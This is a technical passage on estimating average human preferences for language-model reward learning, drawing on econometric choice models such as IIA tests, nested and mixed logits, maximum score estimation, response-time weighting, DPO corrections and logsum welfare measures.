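Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models generally violates the equation. In their example with response 3, response 1 leads response 3 by 1.79 in log-odds, and response 2 leads response 3 by 0.55. If the equation held, response 1 would lead response 2 by the difference, 1.24, but in direct comparisons it trails by 0.01. No set of rewards can match all three pairs, and the pooled logit's estimates are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

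The failure can also be tiny. To prove their result, Shirali and colleagues use two equally large groups with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and of 1, 2 and 4 for the same three responses. Adding the log-odds of the first response against the second and the second against the third gives −2.42, while comparing the first and third directly gives −2.40. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 150,000 marks per pair, compared with about 40 in the example where response 3 reverses the order. A developer with enough repeated marks on some triples of responses can check whether the log-odds add up. But passing the check doesn't make it safe to fit a pooled logit to larger sets, since the annotators in the Oppenheimer example would pass it.

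### Testing Luce's condition

McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, introduced what became the best-known test. The analyst first fits a logit to all the choices. The next step is to remove one or more options, along with everybody who chose them, and fit the logit again to the remaining choices. If Luce's IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients and should differ only by sampling error. The test statistic is

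$$HM = (\hat w_D - \hat w_C)^\top \big(\Omega_D - \Omega_C\big)^{-1} (\hat w_D - \hat w_C)$$

where $\hat w_C$ and $\hat w_D$ are the coefficients from the full and the reduced set of options, and $\Omega_C$ and $\Omega_D$ are their covariance matrices. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution if IIA holds, and a large value is evidence against it. SAS gives an example with commuters who choose among 12 arrival times. The test rejects IIA for three of the times, which the documentation takes as partial support for grouping arrivals that are approximately on time.

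Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao proposed an alternative test that compares likelihoods. The analyst randomly divides the sample into halves A and B, fits the full logit to each, and averages the two sets of coefficients with weights of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. The analyst then refits the logit in half B using only the reduced set of options. The test statistic is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the refitted coefficients and the averaged ones. The weights correct for using half B twice. An older test that used the whole sample for both fits accepted IIA too often, while using separate halves for the two fits led to too many rejections.

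In *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Fry and Harris (1993) checked six tests on simulated choices among three options, with samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 people. When IIA was true, the Hausman-McFadden test behaved erratically and tended to reject too often at the 1% and 5% levels. Its statistic can even be negative, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. The Small-Hsiao test rejected at about the right rate, especially in larger samples, but they concluded that tests based on removing options generally have very poor properties in small samples. In *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (1998), they applied IIA tests to sentencing data from British magistrates' courts, and whether IIA was rejected depended on the test.

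Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, found in further simulations that the tests' error rates depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed. They note that the tests often reject IIA for options that seem distinct and accept it for close substitutes, the opposite of what they should do. They call tests that rely on a reduced set of options "unsatisfactory for applied work".

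These tests can also miss the reversal in the Oppenheimer example, because removing an option from the analysis doesn't show what people would have chosen from a smaller set. If the logit gives every response its own reward, removing two of the informative responses leaves one informative response with 20% of the original choices and the concise one with 40%. The odds between them are the same as before, so the test detects no violation.

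Developers can find that out directly because they decide which responses annotators see. One randomly chosen group could compare an informative response with a concise one, while another group chooses from all four. The odds would be 3 to 2 in favour of the informative response in the first group and 2 to 1 against it in the second. About 40 annotators per group would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Reward learning has an advantage here over transport research, where researchers usually can't randomise which trains and roads exist.

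### Letting similar responses compete with each other

Economists' simplest remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar options into groups called nests and lets their random parts be correlated within a nest. The probability of choosing option $i$ from nest $B$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/\lambda_B}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{V_j/\lambda_B}} \times \frac{e^{\lambda_B I_B}}{\sum_K e^{\lambda_K I_K}}, \qquad I_B = \log \sum_{j \in B} e^{V_j/\lambda_B}$$

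The right-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the nest, and the left-hand fraction is the probability of choosing option $i$ within it. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda = 1$, the random parts are independent and the formula reduces to the logit. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the options in a nest become perfect substitutes.

Put the three informative responses in one nest, each with utility $V$, and set the utility of the concise response to 0. The nest's combined utility is then $V + \lambda \log 3$. Since 60% of people choose from the nest, this must equal log 1.5, so

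$$V = \log 1.5 - \lambda \log 3 = 0.41 - 1.10\,\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this gives −0.69, the logit's reversed answer. With $\lambda = 0$ it gives 0.41, the answer from pairs. The sign is right only if $\lambda$ is below 0.37, so adding a nest doesn't guarantee the right order, and choices from this set of four alone can't determine $\lambda$. Comparisons between one informative response and the concise one determine $V$, because when the nest has only one member, $V$ is 0.41 whatever $\lambda$ is. Combining the two kinds of data then gives $\lambda = 0$.

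The difficulty in reward learning is choosing the nests. A transport researcher knows that the two buses belong in the same nest, but two answers to a prompt may be alike in length and differ in content, and every prompt has new answers. A developer could group responses with similar features, but the nests would depend on which features count toward similarity.

The probit model allows any pattern of correlation between options, so it needs no nests. The correlations matter because independent normal random parts, like independent Gumbel ones, would still give three equally attractive options a probability of one third each. With four options, a probit has five covariance parameters to estimate once the unit of utility is fixed, and its choice probabilities have no simple formula. Reward learning can't estimate a separate correlation for each pair of responses, since most responses appear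 only once, so the correlations have to come from the features. If people's coefficients vary with covariance matrix $\Omega$, then differences in taste alone give the utilities of two responses with features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ a covariance of $\phi_1^\top \Omega\, \phi_2$.

A mixed logit generates the same covariance by letting tastes vary. It drops Luce's IIA for the population but keeps it for each person, so it solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example with opposite tastes for length, a mixed logit with the true coefficients describes the population exactly, yet adding a paraphrase of the short response cut the long one's share from 50% to 42.5%. With real annotators, the share would probably stay at 50%, because anything else that makes them like one version of the short response makes them like the other. The error shrinks as tastes become stronger relative to noise,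 and a developer could also reduce it by putting nests inside the mixed logit.

### Counting near-duplicates once

Another approach keeps the pooled logit but gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) developed it for pairwise comparisons, where near-duplicates distort the Borda count. In the paper's example, 40% of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another 30% rank them 3, 1, 2, and the remaining 30% rank them 2, 3, 1. Response 1 has the highest Borda count, but adding an exact copy of response 3 puts response 2 in front. This happens because, with noisy choices, response 2 beats response 3 by 64% to 36% while response 1 loses to it by 45% to 55%, and adding the copy counts both results twice.

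To prevent this, Procaccia and colleagues represent every possible response as a point in a space of features. Each observed response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$ equal to the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other observed response. Two near-copies divide roughly the territory that one of them would have had alone. The weighted loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{x, y} w(x)\, w(y)\, P(x \text{ beats } y)\, \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_{y} w(y)\, r(y)^2$$

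where $\kappa$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large. The result ranks responses by a weighted Borda count. They prove that adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one changes the rewards as little as one likes, provided annotators' utilities change smoothly with the features.

They also tried it on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o-mini had written with a focus on food, art or romance. GPT-4o-mini also simulated three types of annotator whose preferences formed a cycle like the one above. With 1,000 comparisons, the ordinary reward model scored romance highest. When they added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to those about food, it scored art highest instead. The weighted model's average scores for the three topics hardly changed.

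Its main weakness is the measure of distance. A medical answer with the wrong dose may have almost the same language model features as the correct one, yet annotators would value them very differently. The analyst also has to define the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues tried two definitions, and romance still ranked first under both. They don't know how common near-duplicates are in real datasets, and their theory assumes many comparisons of every pair.

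Weights of this kind don't restore Arrow's condition. Green is not a copy of red or blue, so adding it could still reverse the order of those two in a weighted Borda count. But the same idea extends to choices among several responses. If each of the three informative responses counts as a third of a response in the logit's formula, their combined share is $e^V/(e^V + 1)$. Setting this share to 60% gives $V = 0.41$, the correct gap.

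### When to show more than two responses

An earlier section showed that three-way choices can reveal how much tastes vary, even when nobody records who made them. The advice to fit pooled logits only to pairs is consistent with this, because a pooled logit has no parameter for the variance of tastes, and the choices that reveal it distort the model's scores. In that section's example, annotators with opposite tastes for length rarely chose the medium of three responses, which departs from Luce's IIA. A mixed logit can attribute this departure to the variance of tastes, but a pooled logit scores the medium response 1.3 lower than the long and short ones, although all three have the same average utility and tie in every pair.

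A developer who intends to fit a pooled logit should therefore collect pairs. If annotators do see four responses, asking them to rank all four is safer than asking for the best one. Xu and colleagues suggest turning a choice from a larger set into several pairwise ones, but the usual shortcut, which records the chosen response as beating each of the others, can produce the same reversal. In the example with one concise and three informative responses, the concise one would beat each informative one twice as often as it lost to it. In full rankings, 60% of people put any given informative response above the concise one, so pairs taken from rankings give the right order.

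If the developer plans to model differences in taste and the data are anonymous, three-way choices are worth collecting. Mixing them with choices between pairs drawn from the same responses helps to separate differing tastes from similarities between responses, because the set of options varies. The responses should also differ from one another, as they do by design in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, so that annotators with similar tastes don't split their choices among near-identical responses.

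The conflict largely disappears when the data identify which annotator made each judgment. Two different pairs judged by the same person also provide information about how tastes vary. A developer can therefore collect pairs, fit either kind of model to them, and use three-way choices only when correlations between particular responses matter.

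## Estimating the average preference without modelling each group

A developer who only needs average utility may not have to learn how tastes are distributed. Mixed logits and latent classes require a lot of computation and data that show which annotator made each choice, and averaging discards most of the detail they produce. More direct methods each have their own requirement, such as an assumption that disagreement is symmetric, a record of how long annotators took to respond, or extra responses from the same people.

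### Which side has the majority

The pooled logit misses average utility because it tries to match the share of annotators who prefer each response, and that share depends on how much they disagree as well as on their average. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues only uses which response has the majority. It replaces cross-entropy with classification error, choosing the reward function $r$ that maximises

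$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y - 1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\big]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the annotator chose response 1 and 0 otherwise. A comparison adds 1 if the response with the higher reward won and subtracts 1 if it lost, so the estimator finds the reward function that predicts the most marks correctly.

The link to average utility takes a few lines to prove. Let $m$ be the average utility difference between two responses and $e$ an annotator's departure from it. The share choosing response 1 is $g(m) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(m + e)]$. Suppose that disagreement is symmetric, so that $e$ and $-e$ have the same distribution. Since $\sigma(-e) = 1 - \sigma(e)$,

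$$g(0) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(e)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(-e)] = 1 - g(0)$$

and therefore $g(0) = 1/2$. The function $g$ is increasing, so response 1 wins a majority exactly when $m$ is positive. Normally distributed coefficients, the usual choice in a mixed logit, satisfy the condition.

In the earlier example, annotators agreed about accuracy (a weight of 1) but were split over length (3 or −1), and the pooled logit gave length half the weight it should have. With enough data, the sign estimator recovers the correct, equal weights. Suppose one response is 1 unit less accurate than another and 1.5 units longer. Average utility favours it by 0.5, and annotators choose it 52.3% of the time. The pooled reward ranks it lower, which the sign estimator would count as an error.

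Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry separately for each response, but the proof needs symmetry in the differences between responses. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three groups whose rankings form a cycle, each group's first, second and third choices have utilities of 1, 0 and −1. Utilities for each response are then symmetric around zero, but two groups favour response 1 over response 2 by 1 unit and the remaining group favours response 2 by 2 units. If we raise everybody's utility for response 2 by 0.05, response 2 has the higher average utility, but response 1 still wins 52% of the marks. With linear utilities, the differences are symmetric if the whole coefficient vector is symmetric around its mean.

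The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the distances between them. In a linear model, the order determines the direction of the mean coefficient vector, and a developer can make up for its unknown length by tuning the KL penalty. With a more flexible reward model, two reward functions can rank every response identically and still produce different policies.

### Manski's maximum score estimator

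The economist Charles Manski proposed the same objective in 1975. Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, describe Manski's maximum score estimator, which in its standard form chooses coefficients $b$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(Y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \mathbf{1}\{b \cdot d_i > 0\}$$

where $d_i$ contains the feature differences. Apart from ties, $\mathrm{sign}(t) = 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{t > 0\} - 1$. Substituting this into the sign estimator's objective gives four times Manski's sum, plus a term that doesn't involve $b$, so both objectives have the same maximum.

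The method tolerates differences in taste because Manski's model requires only that the random part of utility have a median of zero for every pair. The spread of the random part may vary with the features in any way. The random part can therefore include the differences in taste that the pooled logit leaves out, as long as they are symmetric around the average.

The price is slow convergence. Suppose the estimated coefficient vector is off by a small angle $\alpha$. It then misclassifies a fraction of pairs proportional to $\alpha$, and these are close pairs whose shares differ from 50% by an amount also proportional to $\alpha$. The error therefore costs only about $\alpha^2$ in accuracy. Sampling noise in the accuracy of those same pairs is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. Setting the two equal gives

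$$\alpha^2 \approx \sqrt{\alpha/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx n^{-1/3}$$

Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard established this cube-root rate in 1990. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit. Aouad and colleagues prove a finite-sample version in which the angle shrinks with $((d-1)/n)^{1/3}$ for $d$ features, up to logarithmic terms. But one constant in their bound worsens as the share of near-identical pairs in the data falls. Hardly any pairs are that close in thousands of dimensions, so the bound guarantees little about a real reward model.

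The objective is a step function, so it has no useful gradient and may have many maxima. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is fast on every problem. Horowitz and Lee report that studies using exact integer programming typically have at most about 1,000 observations and a few parameters. Aouad and colleagues instead replace the sign function with the smooth curve $2\sigma(\lambda t) - 1$ and raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 during training. This allows them to use gradient descent, but it doesn't guarantee that they find the best solution.

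Joel Horowitz introduced a smoothed maximum score estimator in 1992. It converges faster than the unsmoothed version and has a normal distribution in large samples, but needs stronger assumptions. In *The ET Interview* (2024), Horowitz warns that the estimator is not consistent if the amount of smoothing stays fixed as the sample grows. A ceiling of 15 on $\lambda$ holds the smoothing fixed unless the coefficients are free to grow and sharpen the curve, so developers with more data should raise the ceiling.

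**Inference.** The usual bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data to measure its uncertainty, fails for unsmoothed maximum score. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (Patra, Seijo and Sen, 2011) develops a version that works. It outperformed the alternatives in the paper's simulations but, like them, requires solving maximum score's hard optimisation problem repeatedly. Marks that share an annotator or a prompt are also not independent. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) extends the theory to data with two such kinds of overlap.

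Keeping the logistic loss would be simpler. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which it finds the same direction as maximum score at the faster rate. These include Ruud's linearity condition on the features and the requirement that choice shares depend on the features only through the average utility difference. Differences in taste violate the second condition. In the example with accuracy and length, two responses each lead by 0.5 in average utility, but the one that is half a unit more accurate and equally long wins 62% of the marks, while the longer, less accurate one wins 52%.

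### A test on simulated people

Aouad and colleagues compared the sign estimator with the pooled logit on their 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of responses. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated coefficients and the true average was about 63° for the pooled logit and just over 41° for the sign estimator. They also artificially increased the variance of tastes.

| Variance of tastes | Angle, pooled logit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misranked, pooled logit | Pairs misranked, sign estimator |
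|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is larger in the paper's main text, where the share of misranked pairs falls from roughly 13% to under 8%. The simulated tastes didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly for the method to help.

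It is less clear that the gain comes from handling disagreement. The sign estimator's advantage is 22° with the original tastes and only 25° with twelve times the variance. If disagreement caused most of the gap, it should have grown much more. The rest may come from how the two losses behave with 2,880 coefficients and limited data, or from the optimiser's settings. A run in which all 200 people had identical tastes would help settle this, but the lowest variance reported is the original one.

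The people were also simulated, with choice probabilities from the language model GPT-4o-mini. For one pair of responses about coping with a mean boss, it gave one persona an 85% chance of preferring the first response and another exactly 50%. Earlier work found that such simulations predict people's answers to held-out survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but that doesn't show that they reproduce people's preferences between chatbot answers or how consistently people choose.

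Aouad and colleagues also fitted latent-class models, using annotator identities that the sign estimator ignores. Two classes did better than the pooled logit, but three and five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. This was a weak test of modelling groups, because the algorithm assigned each annotator wholly to one class and, according to the description of the data, each annotator made only five comparisons, too few to place people reliably. That description also implies 20,000 comparisons in total, a tenth of the number behind the main result. The experiment doesn't show how the sign estimator would compare with a well-fitted mixed logit on richer panel data.

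### When the minority cares more

Symmetry fails when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. In the earlier 70/30 example, the majority favours response 1 by 1 unit and the minority favours response 2 by 5, so the average preference favours response 2 by 0.8. The majority is 1.8 units from that average, and the minority is 4.2 units from it in the other direction. Response 1 still gets a narrow majority of the marks, so the sign estimator wrongly ranks it first, as the pooled logit does.

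Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily give the sign estimator the right sign. Suppose 70% of annotators have a coefficient of 1 on some feature and 30% have −5, and the differences between responses in that feature follow a standard normal distribution. Predicting that annotators prefer the response with more of the feature is then correct for 50.4% of marks, so the estimator gives the feature a positive coefficient although the mean is −0.8. If the responses in every pair were closer on that feature, the estimated coefficient would be negative. The result therefore depends on the mix of pairs, as it did for the Borda count.

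Developers can detect some violations of the assumptions that utilities are linear and tastes are symmetric. If both hold, the majority cannot change sides when two responses move further apart in the same direction. But here the response with more of the feature wins 45.8% of marks at a difference of 0.5 and 51.4% at a difference of 1. If symmetry fails, the sign estimator amounts to majority rule, so applicants who badly needed to hear about the Pell Grant would be outvoted by a larger group that slightly preferred not to.

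### Response time as a measure of intensity

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators who each make a single choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and response times together. As a person compares two responses, evidence builds up as

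$$W_t = v\,t + B_t$$

where $v$, the drift, is the person's utility difference and $B_t$ is random noise (a standard Brownian motion). The person chooses response 1 when the evidence reaches a threshold $b$ and response 2 when it reaches $-b$. The probability of choosing response 1 is $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the times this is a Bradley-Terry model. With $b = 1/2$, the drift is the utility difference in a logit with noise of 1.

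The average decision time is $b \tanh(bv)/v$. In the 70/30 example, members of the majority take 0.23 units of time on average and members of the minority take 0.10. This difference in decision times can show that the minority cares five times as much, which the choices alone can't show.

The obvious calculation still goes wrong. For one person, the drift equals $b$ times the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average time. Applying that formula to the pooled marks gives +0.07, because it weights people by how long they take and so undercounts the quickest. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice $z_i$ by a weight that depends on its response time $t_i$, and average the results:

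$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, w_b(t_i), \qquad w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 0} \left(\frac{c_k^2}{t} - 1\right) e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k \ge 0} (-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,b$$

They prove that this is the only smooth weight for which the expected value of $z\,w_b(t)$ equals $v$ for every possible drift. The estimate therefore equals average utility in expectation, whatever the distribution of tastes. For fast decisions the weight is close to $b/t - 1/b$, where $b/t$ is the distance the evidence covered divided by the time it took, and subtracting $1/b$ corrects for luck.

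| Decision time (with $b = 1/2$) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |

In the 70/30 example, the expected estimate is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, which equals the true average preference. If the threshold is known and the model holds exactly, about 140 timed marks are enough to put the estimate two standard errors below zero. Without times, no number of marks on this pair would be enough to determine the sign.

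In practice the threshold has to be estimated too. Very fast decisions are mostly luck, so how often they occur depends on $b$ much more than on anyone's drift. Echenique and colleagues therefore calculate $L(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{-\lambda t_i}$, which for large $\lambda$ depends mainly on the fastest decisions, and estimate the threshold as

$$\hat b = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

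For a reward model with features, they use each $z_i\,w_{\hat b}(t_i)$ as a noisy measurement of that annotator's utility difference and fit the coefficients by ordinary linear regression. Individual departures from the average cancel out in a linear regression but not in a logit.

In simulations, this method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the pooled logit's levelled off. The method was only moderately less accurate when the threshold had to be estimated than when it was known. But the simulated choices came from a drift-diffusion model, so the simulations don't test whether people's choices follow that model.

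Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's coefficients separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous subsamples. With 5,000 choices, the error was less than 4° with response times (a cosine similarity of about 0.998), compared with between 6° and 7° for the pooled logit (0.993 to 0.994). This is a real improvement, but the model had only two coefficients and the pooled logit was already close.

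### Careful annotators and long texts

The method assumes that everyone has the same evidence threshold. A more careful annotator would wait for more evidence, and so would be slower and more consistent. In a logit, this consistency appears as a higher scale, but this method gives slow decisions little weight, so the annotator looks indifferent.

Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds vary, their estimate of the threshold approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose everybody's drift is 1, but half of the annotators have a threshold of 1/2 and half have a threshold of 1. With enough data, the estimated threshold approaches 1/2, and the half with the higher threshold contributes as if its average drift were only 0.12. Small differences in threshold cause only small errors. A developer can estimate separate thresholds for recorded groups, such as different tasks or annotation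 interfaces, but not for anonymous individuals with one mark each.

Reading time is a bigger obstacle for language models. Someone comparing two long answers may read for minutes and decide in seconds. If reading adds a constant delay $a$ to every response time, it raises the threshold estimate by about $3a\sqrt{\lambda/2}$, an error that grows as $\lambda$ rises with the sample size. In Echenique and colleagues' simulations, where the true threshold was 1.25, a delay of 0.1 would raise the estimate to about 2.3 with 5,000 marks. They provide a corrected estimator, but it assumes that the delay is the same for everybody, and real reading times depend on the text and the reader.

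They suggest treating length as another feature that influences the drift. That doesn't seem to address the problem, since a feature in the drift pushes the annotator towards one of the responses, while a long text delays both choices. Timing the decision from when the annotator finishes reading might work better, though many people will have decided by then.

Annotators can also respond quickly for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preferences. One who always picks the longer answer immediately to save time would appear to have a strong preference for length. The standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody has yet tested the method on comparisons between language model responses.

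### Correcting for disagreement with a second label

Shirali and colleagues use another kind of extra data, two comparisons by the same annotator. As an earlier section described, these allow a developer to estimate the variance $V$ of annotators' utility differences for a pair. Shirali and colleagues put that variance into DPO. If $h$ is the difference in the policy's implicit reward between the two responses, they replace the usual choice probability $\sigma(h)$ with

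$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Standard DPO has $\alpha = 0$, while the theoretically recommended value is $\alpha = 1$. The extra term offsets the effect of disagreement, which pulls choice shares towards 50%. For example, if half the annotators favour response 1 by 2 units and half are indifferent, the average difference is 1 and the variance is 1. Annotators choose response 1 in 69% of comparisons, which a pooled logit converts to a difference of 0.8. The correction raises the estimate to about 1.

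They tested this in a simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of user wanted responses 10 steps before the prompt's position, at it, or 10 steps after it. Average reward was highest near the two outer positions, but DPO favoured the middle. With $\alpha = 1$, the theoretical value, the corrected policy already favoured the outer positions, and larger values brought it closer to the best policy. This further improvement suggests that the approximation leaves out a good deal when tastes differ this much.

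The correction doesn't fix the 70/30 example. The extra term is zero at $h = 0$, because $\sigma''(0) = 0$, so the model predicts an even split whatever the variance. A 51.4% share therefore still leads to a positive $h$ if training starts from zero. With the variance estimated by their formula, $h$ settles at about +0.10, compared with +0.06 for ordinary DPO. The correction makes the error larger because it enlarges differences without changing their sign.

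### Consistency at the cost of most of the data

With still more information, a developer can recover average utility exactly. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types of user, and one annotator of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all $K$ agree. If type $u$ has utility difference $\Delta_u$, the odds of a unanimous vote for response 1 rather than response 2 are

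$$\prod_{u=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_{u=1}^{K} \Delta_u\Big)$$

because $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$. The unanimous pairs therefore follow a logit whose utility difference is $K$ times the average. DPO with its implicit reward multiplied by $K$ in the loss learns the right policy from them, without assuming symmetry.

The method discards nearly all the votes when annotators disagree strongly. Suppose each panel in the 70/30 example has ten annotators, seven from the majority and three from the minority. A unanimous vote is about 3,000 times as likely to favour response 2, so the method ranks the responses correctly. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so getting one usable comparison means paying for about 100,000 marks.

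Shirali and colleagues prove that a better loss function can't avoid this. With more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly must discard every pair on which the panel disagrees. The theorem covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to them.

This loss modestly outperformed pooling in their Llama-3-8B experiment, which avoided the problem by redrawing three simulated annotators' votes on each pair until all three agreed. Real annotators would not keep changing their answers until they agreed, and the method used more votes per pair than the pooled model.

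As a practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the comparisons with that average, and running ordinary DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data and is consistent if each type's rewards can be learned. But it again requires a separate model for each type, and it requires knowing which annotators belong to which type.

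## From estimated utilities to a measure of welfare

A fitted choice model gives utilities, but a developer also wants to know how much better off people would be with one system than with another. Transport planners face the same problem when they decide whether a new railway is worth its cost. They use the logsum, which turns estimated utilities into an amount of money. Part of this calculation applies unchanged to language models, but converting utilities to money requires a price, and annotators don't face one.

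### The expected utility of the best option

Suppose that a traveller's utility for option $j$ is $V_j + \varepsilon_j$, where the random parts are independent Gumbel variables. The best option has a utility below $z$ only if every option does, so

$$P\big(\max_j U_j \le z\big) = \prod_j \exp\!\big(-e^{-(z - V_j)}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(z - I)}\big), \qquad I = \log \sum_j e^{V_j}$$

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logsum $I$. A standard Gumbel variable has a mean of about 0.577, so the traveller's expected utility is $I + 0.577$. The constant is the same before and after any change, so it drops out of comparisons. With utilities of 1 and 0, the logsum is $\log(e + 1) = 1.31$. It exceeds 1 because the traveller takes the second option whenever its random part makes it the better one.

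Dividing by the marginal utility of money $\alpha$, the utility of one more euro, gives the change in consumer surplus, which is the value of the choice to the traveller in money:

$$\Delta CS = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\log \sum_j e^{V_j^{\text{after}}} - \log \sum_j e^{V_j^{\text{before}}}\right]$$

If cost enters utility linearly, $\alpha$ is minus the cost coefficient. Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen set out the economic theory behind this formula in 1981. According to *The logsum as an evaluation measure* (de Jong, Daly and colleagues, 2005), transport researchers had been using it since about 1970.

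For example, suppose a car and a train both have a utility of 0, and a faster service raises the train's utility to 1. The logsum rises from 0.69 to 1.31. If a euro is worth 0.2 units of utility, the average traveller gains €3.10 per trip. People who already took the train gain €5, people who stay in their cars gain nothing, and those who switch gain between €0 and €5.

### How transport planners use it

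Most official appraisals use a simpler approximation. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) recommends the rule of a half, which multiplies the fall in the cost of a trip by the average of the number of trips before and after. In the train example, the train's share rises from 50% to 73%, so the rule gives ½ × (0.50 + 0.73) × €5 = €3.08, almost the same as the logsum. But the rule fails when a project adds a new mode of transport, because the new mode has no earlier cost to compare with, whereas the logsum can include the new mode as another term.

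De Jong and colleagues compared the two methods on a proposed high-speed railway linking Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam and Utrecht. With the usual method, travellers' benefits for 2020 were €24 million when they counted only time on the train, and €58 million when they included travel to and from stations. With the logsum, the benefits were €44–51 million when they converted utility to minutes and then to money, and €56 million when they used the model's cost coefficients. Options that cost nothing, such as cycling, caused problems for the second conversion, so they treated these as costing one guilder.

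The logsum is still in use. *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change* (Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a report to the same UK department, gives a logsum formula for travellers' benefits that also counts improvements at the destination. Nellthorp and colleagues expect the formula to be inconvenient for many practical models and offer an extended version of the rule of a half as a substitute.

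If people differ in taste, the analyst calculates a logsum for each draw of the coefficients in a mixed logit and averages the results. De Jong and colleagues add that if the price coefficient varies too, the analyst has to convert to money before averaging. Suppose two travellers each gain one unit of utility, and a euro is worth 0.1 units to one and 1 unit to the other. They gain €10 and €1, or €5.50 on average. Dividing the average gain in utility by the average utility of a euro would give €1.82.

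### The same formula in policy training

Training with a KL penalty also has a logsum as its best attainable value. The optimal policy from the first section satisfies $\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] = r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Substituting this into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] + \beta \log Z = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

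The result is a logsum in which each response is weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Up to a constant, it equals the expected utility of the best option for a hypothetical chooser with systematic utilities $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and Gumbel noise multiplied by $\beta$.

The two quantities match exactly but mean different things. A traveller sees the options and takes the best one, whereas a chatbot user normally receives a single response, which the policy draws without access to the random parts of the user's utilities.

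Suppose two responses have utilities of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. The trained policy gives response 1 in 73% of cases, so the user's average utility is 0.73. The KL penalty is 0.11, which leaves an optimal value of 0.62. A traveller with the same utilities also chooses option 1 in 73% of cases but has a logsum of 1.31. The logsum is 0.58 higher than the user's average utility because the traveller chooses whichever option happens to suit them better each time. A developer who read the optimal value as users' welfare would be subtracting a training penalty that is not a loss to users.

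If an interface shows several responses and lets the user pick one, the ordinary logsum applies again, provided the random parts of utility are real benefits.

### Is the random part welfare or error?

The random part of utility can represent differences in taste or people's mistakes, as the first section explained. The value of being able to choose depends on which it represents. The table leaves out the constant 0.577.

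| What the user gets | Welfare if the random part is taste | Welfare if it is error |
|---|---|---|
| Always response 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One draw from the trained policy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
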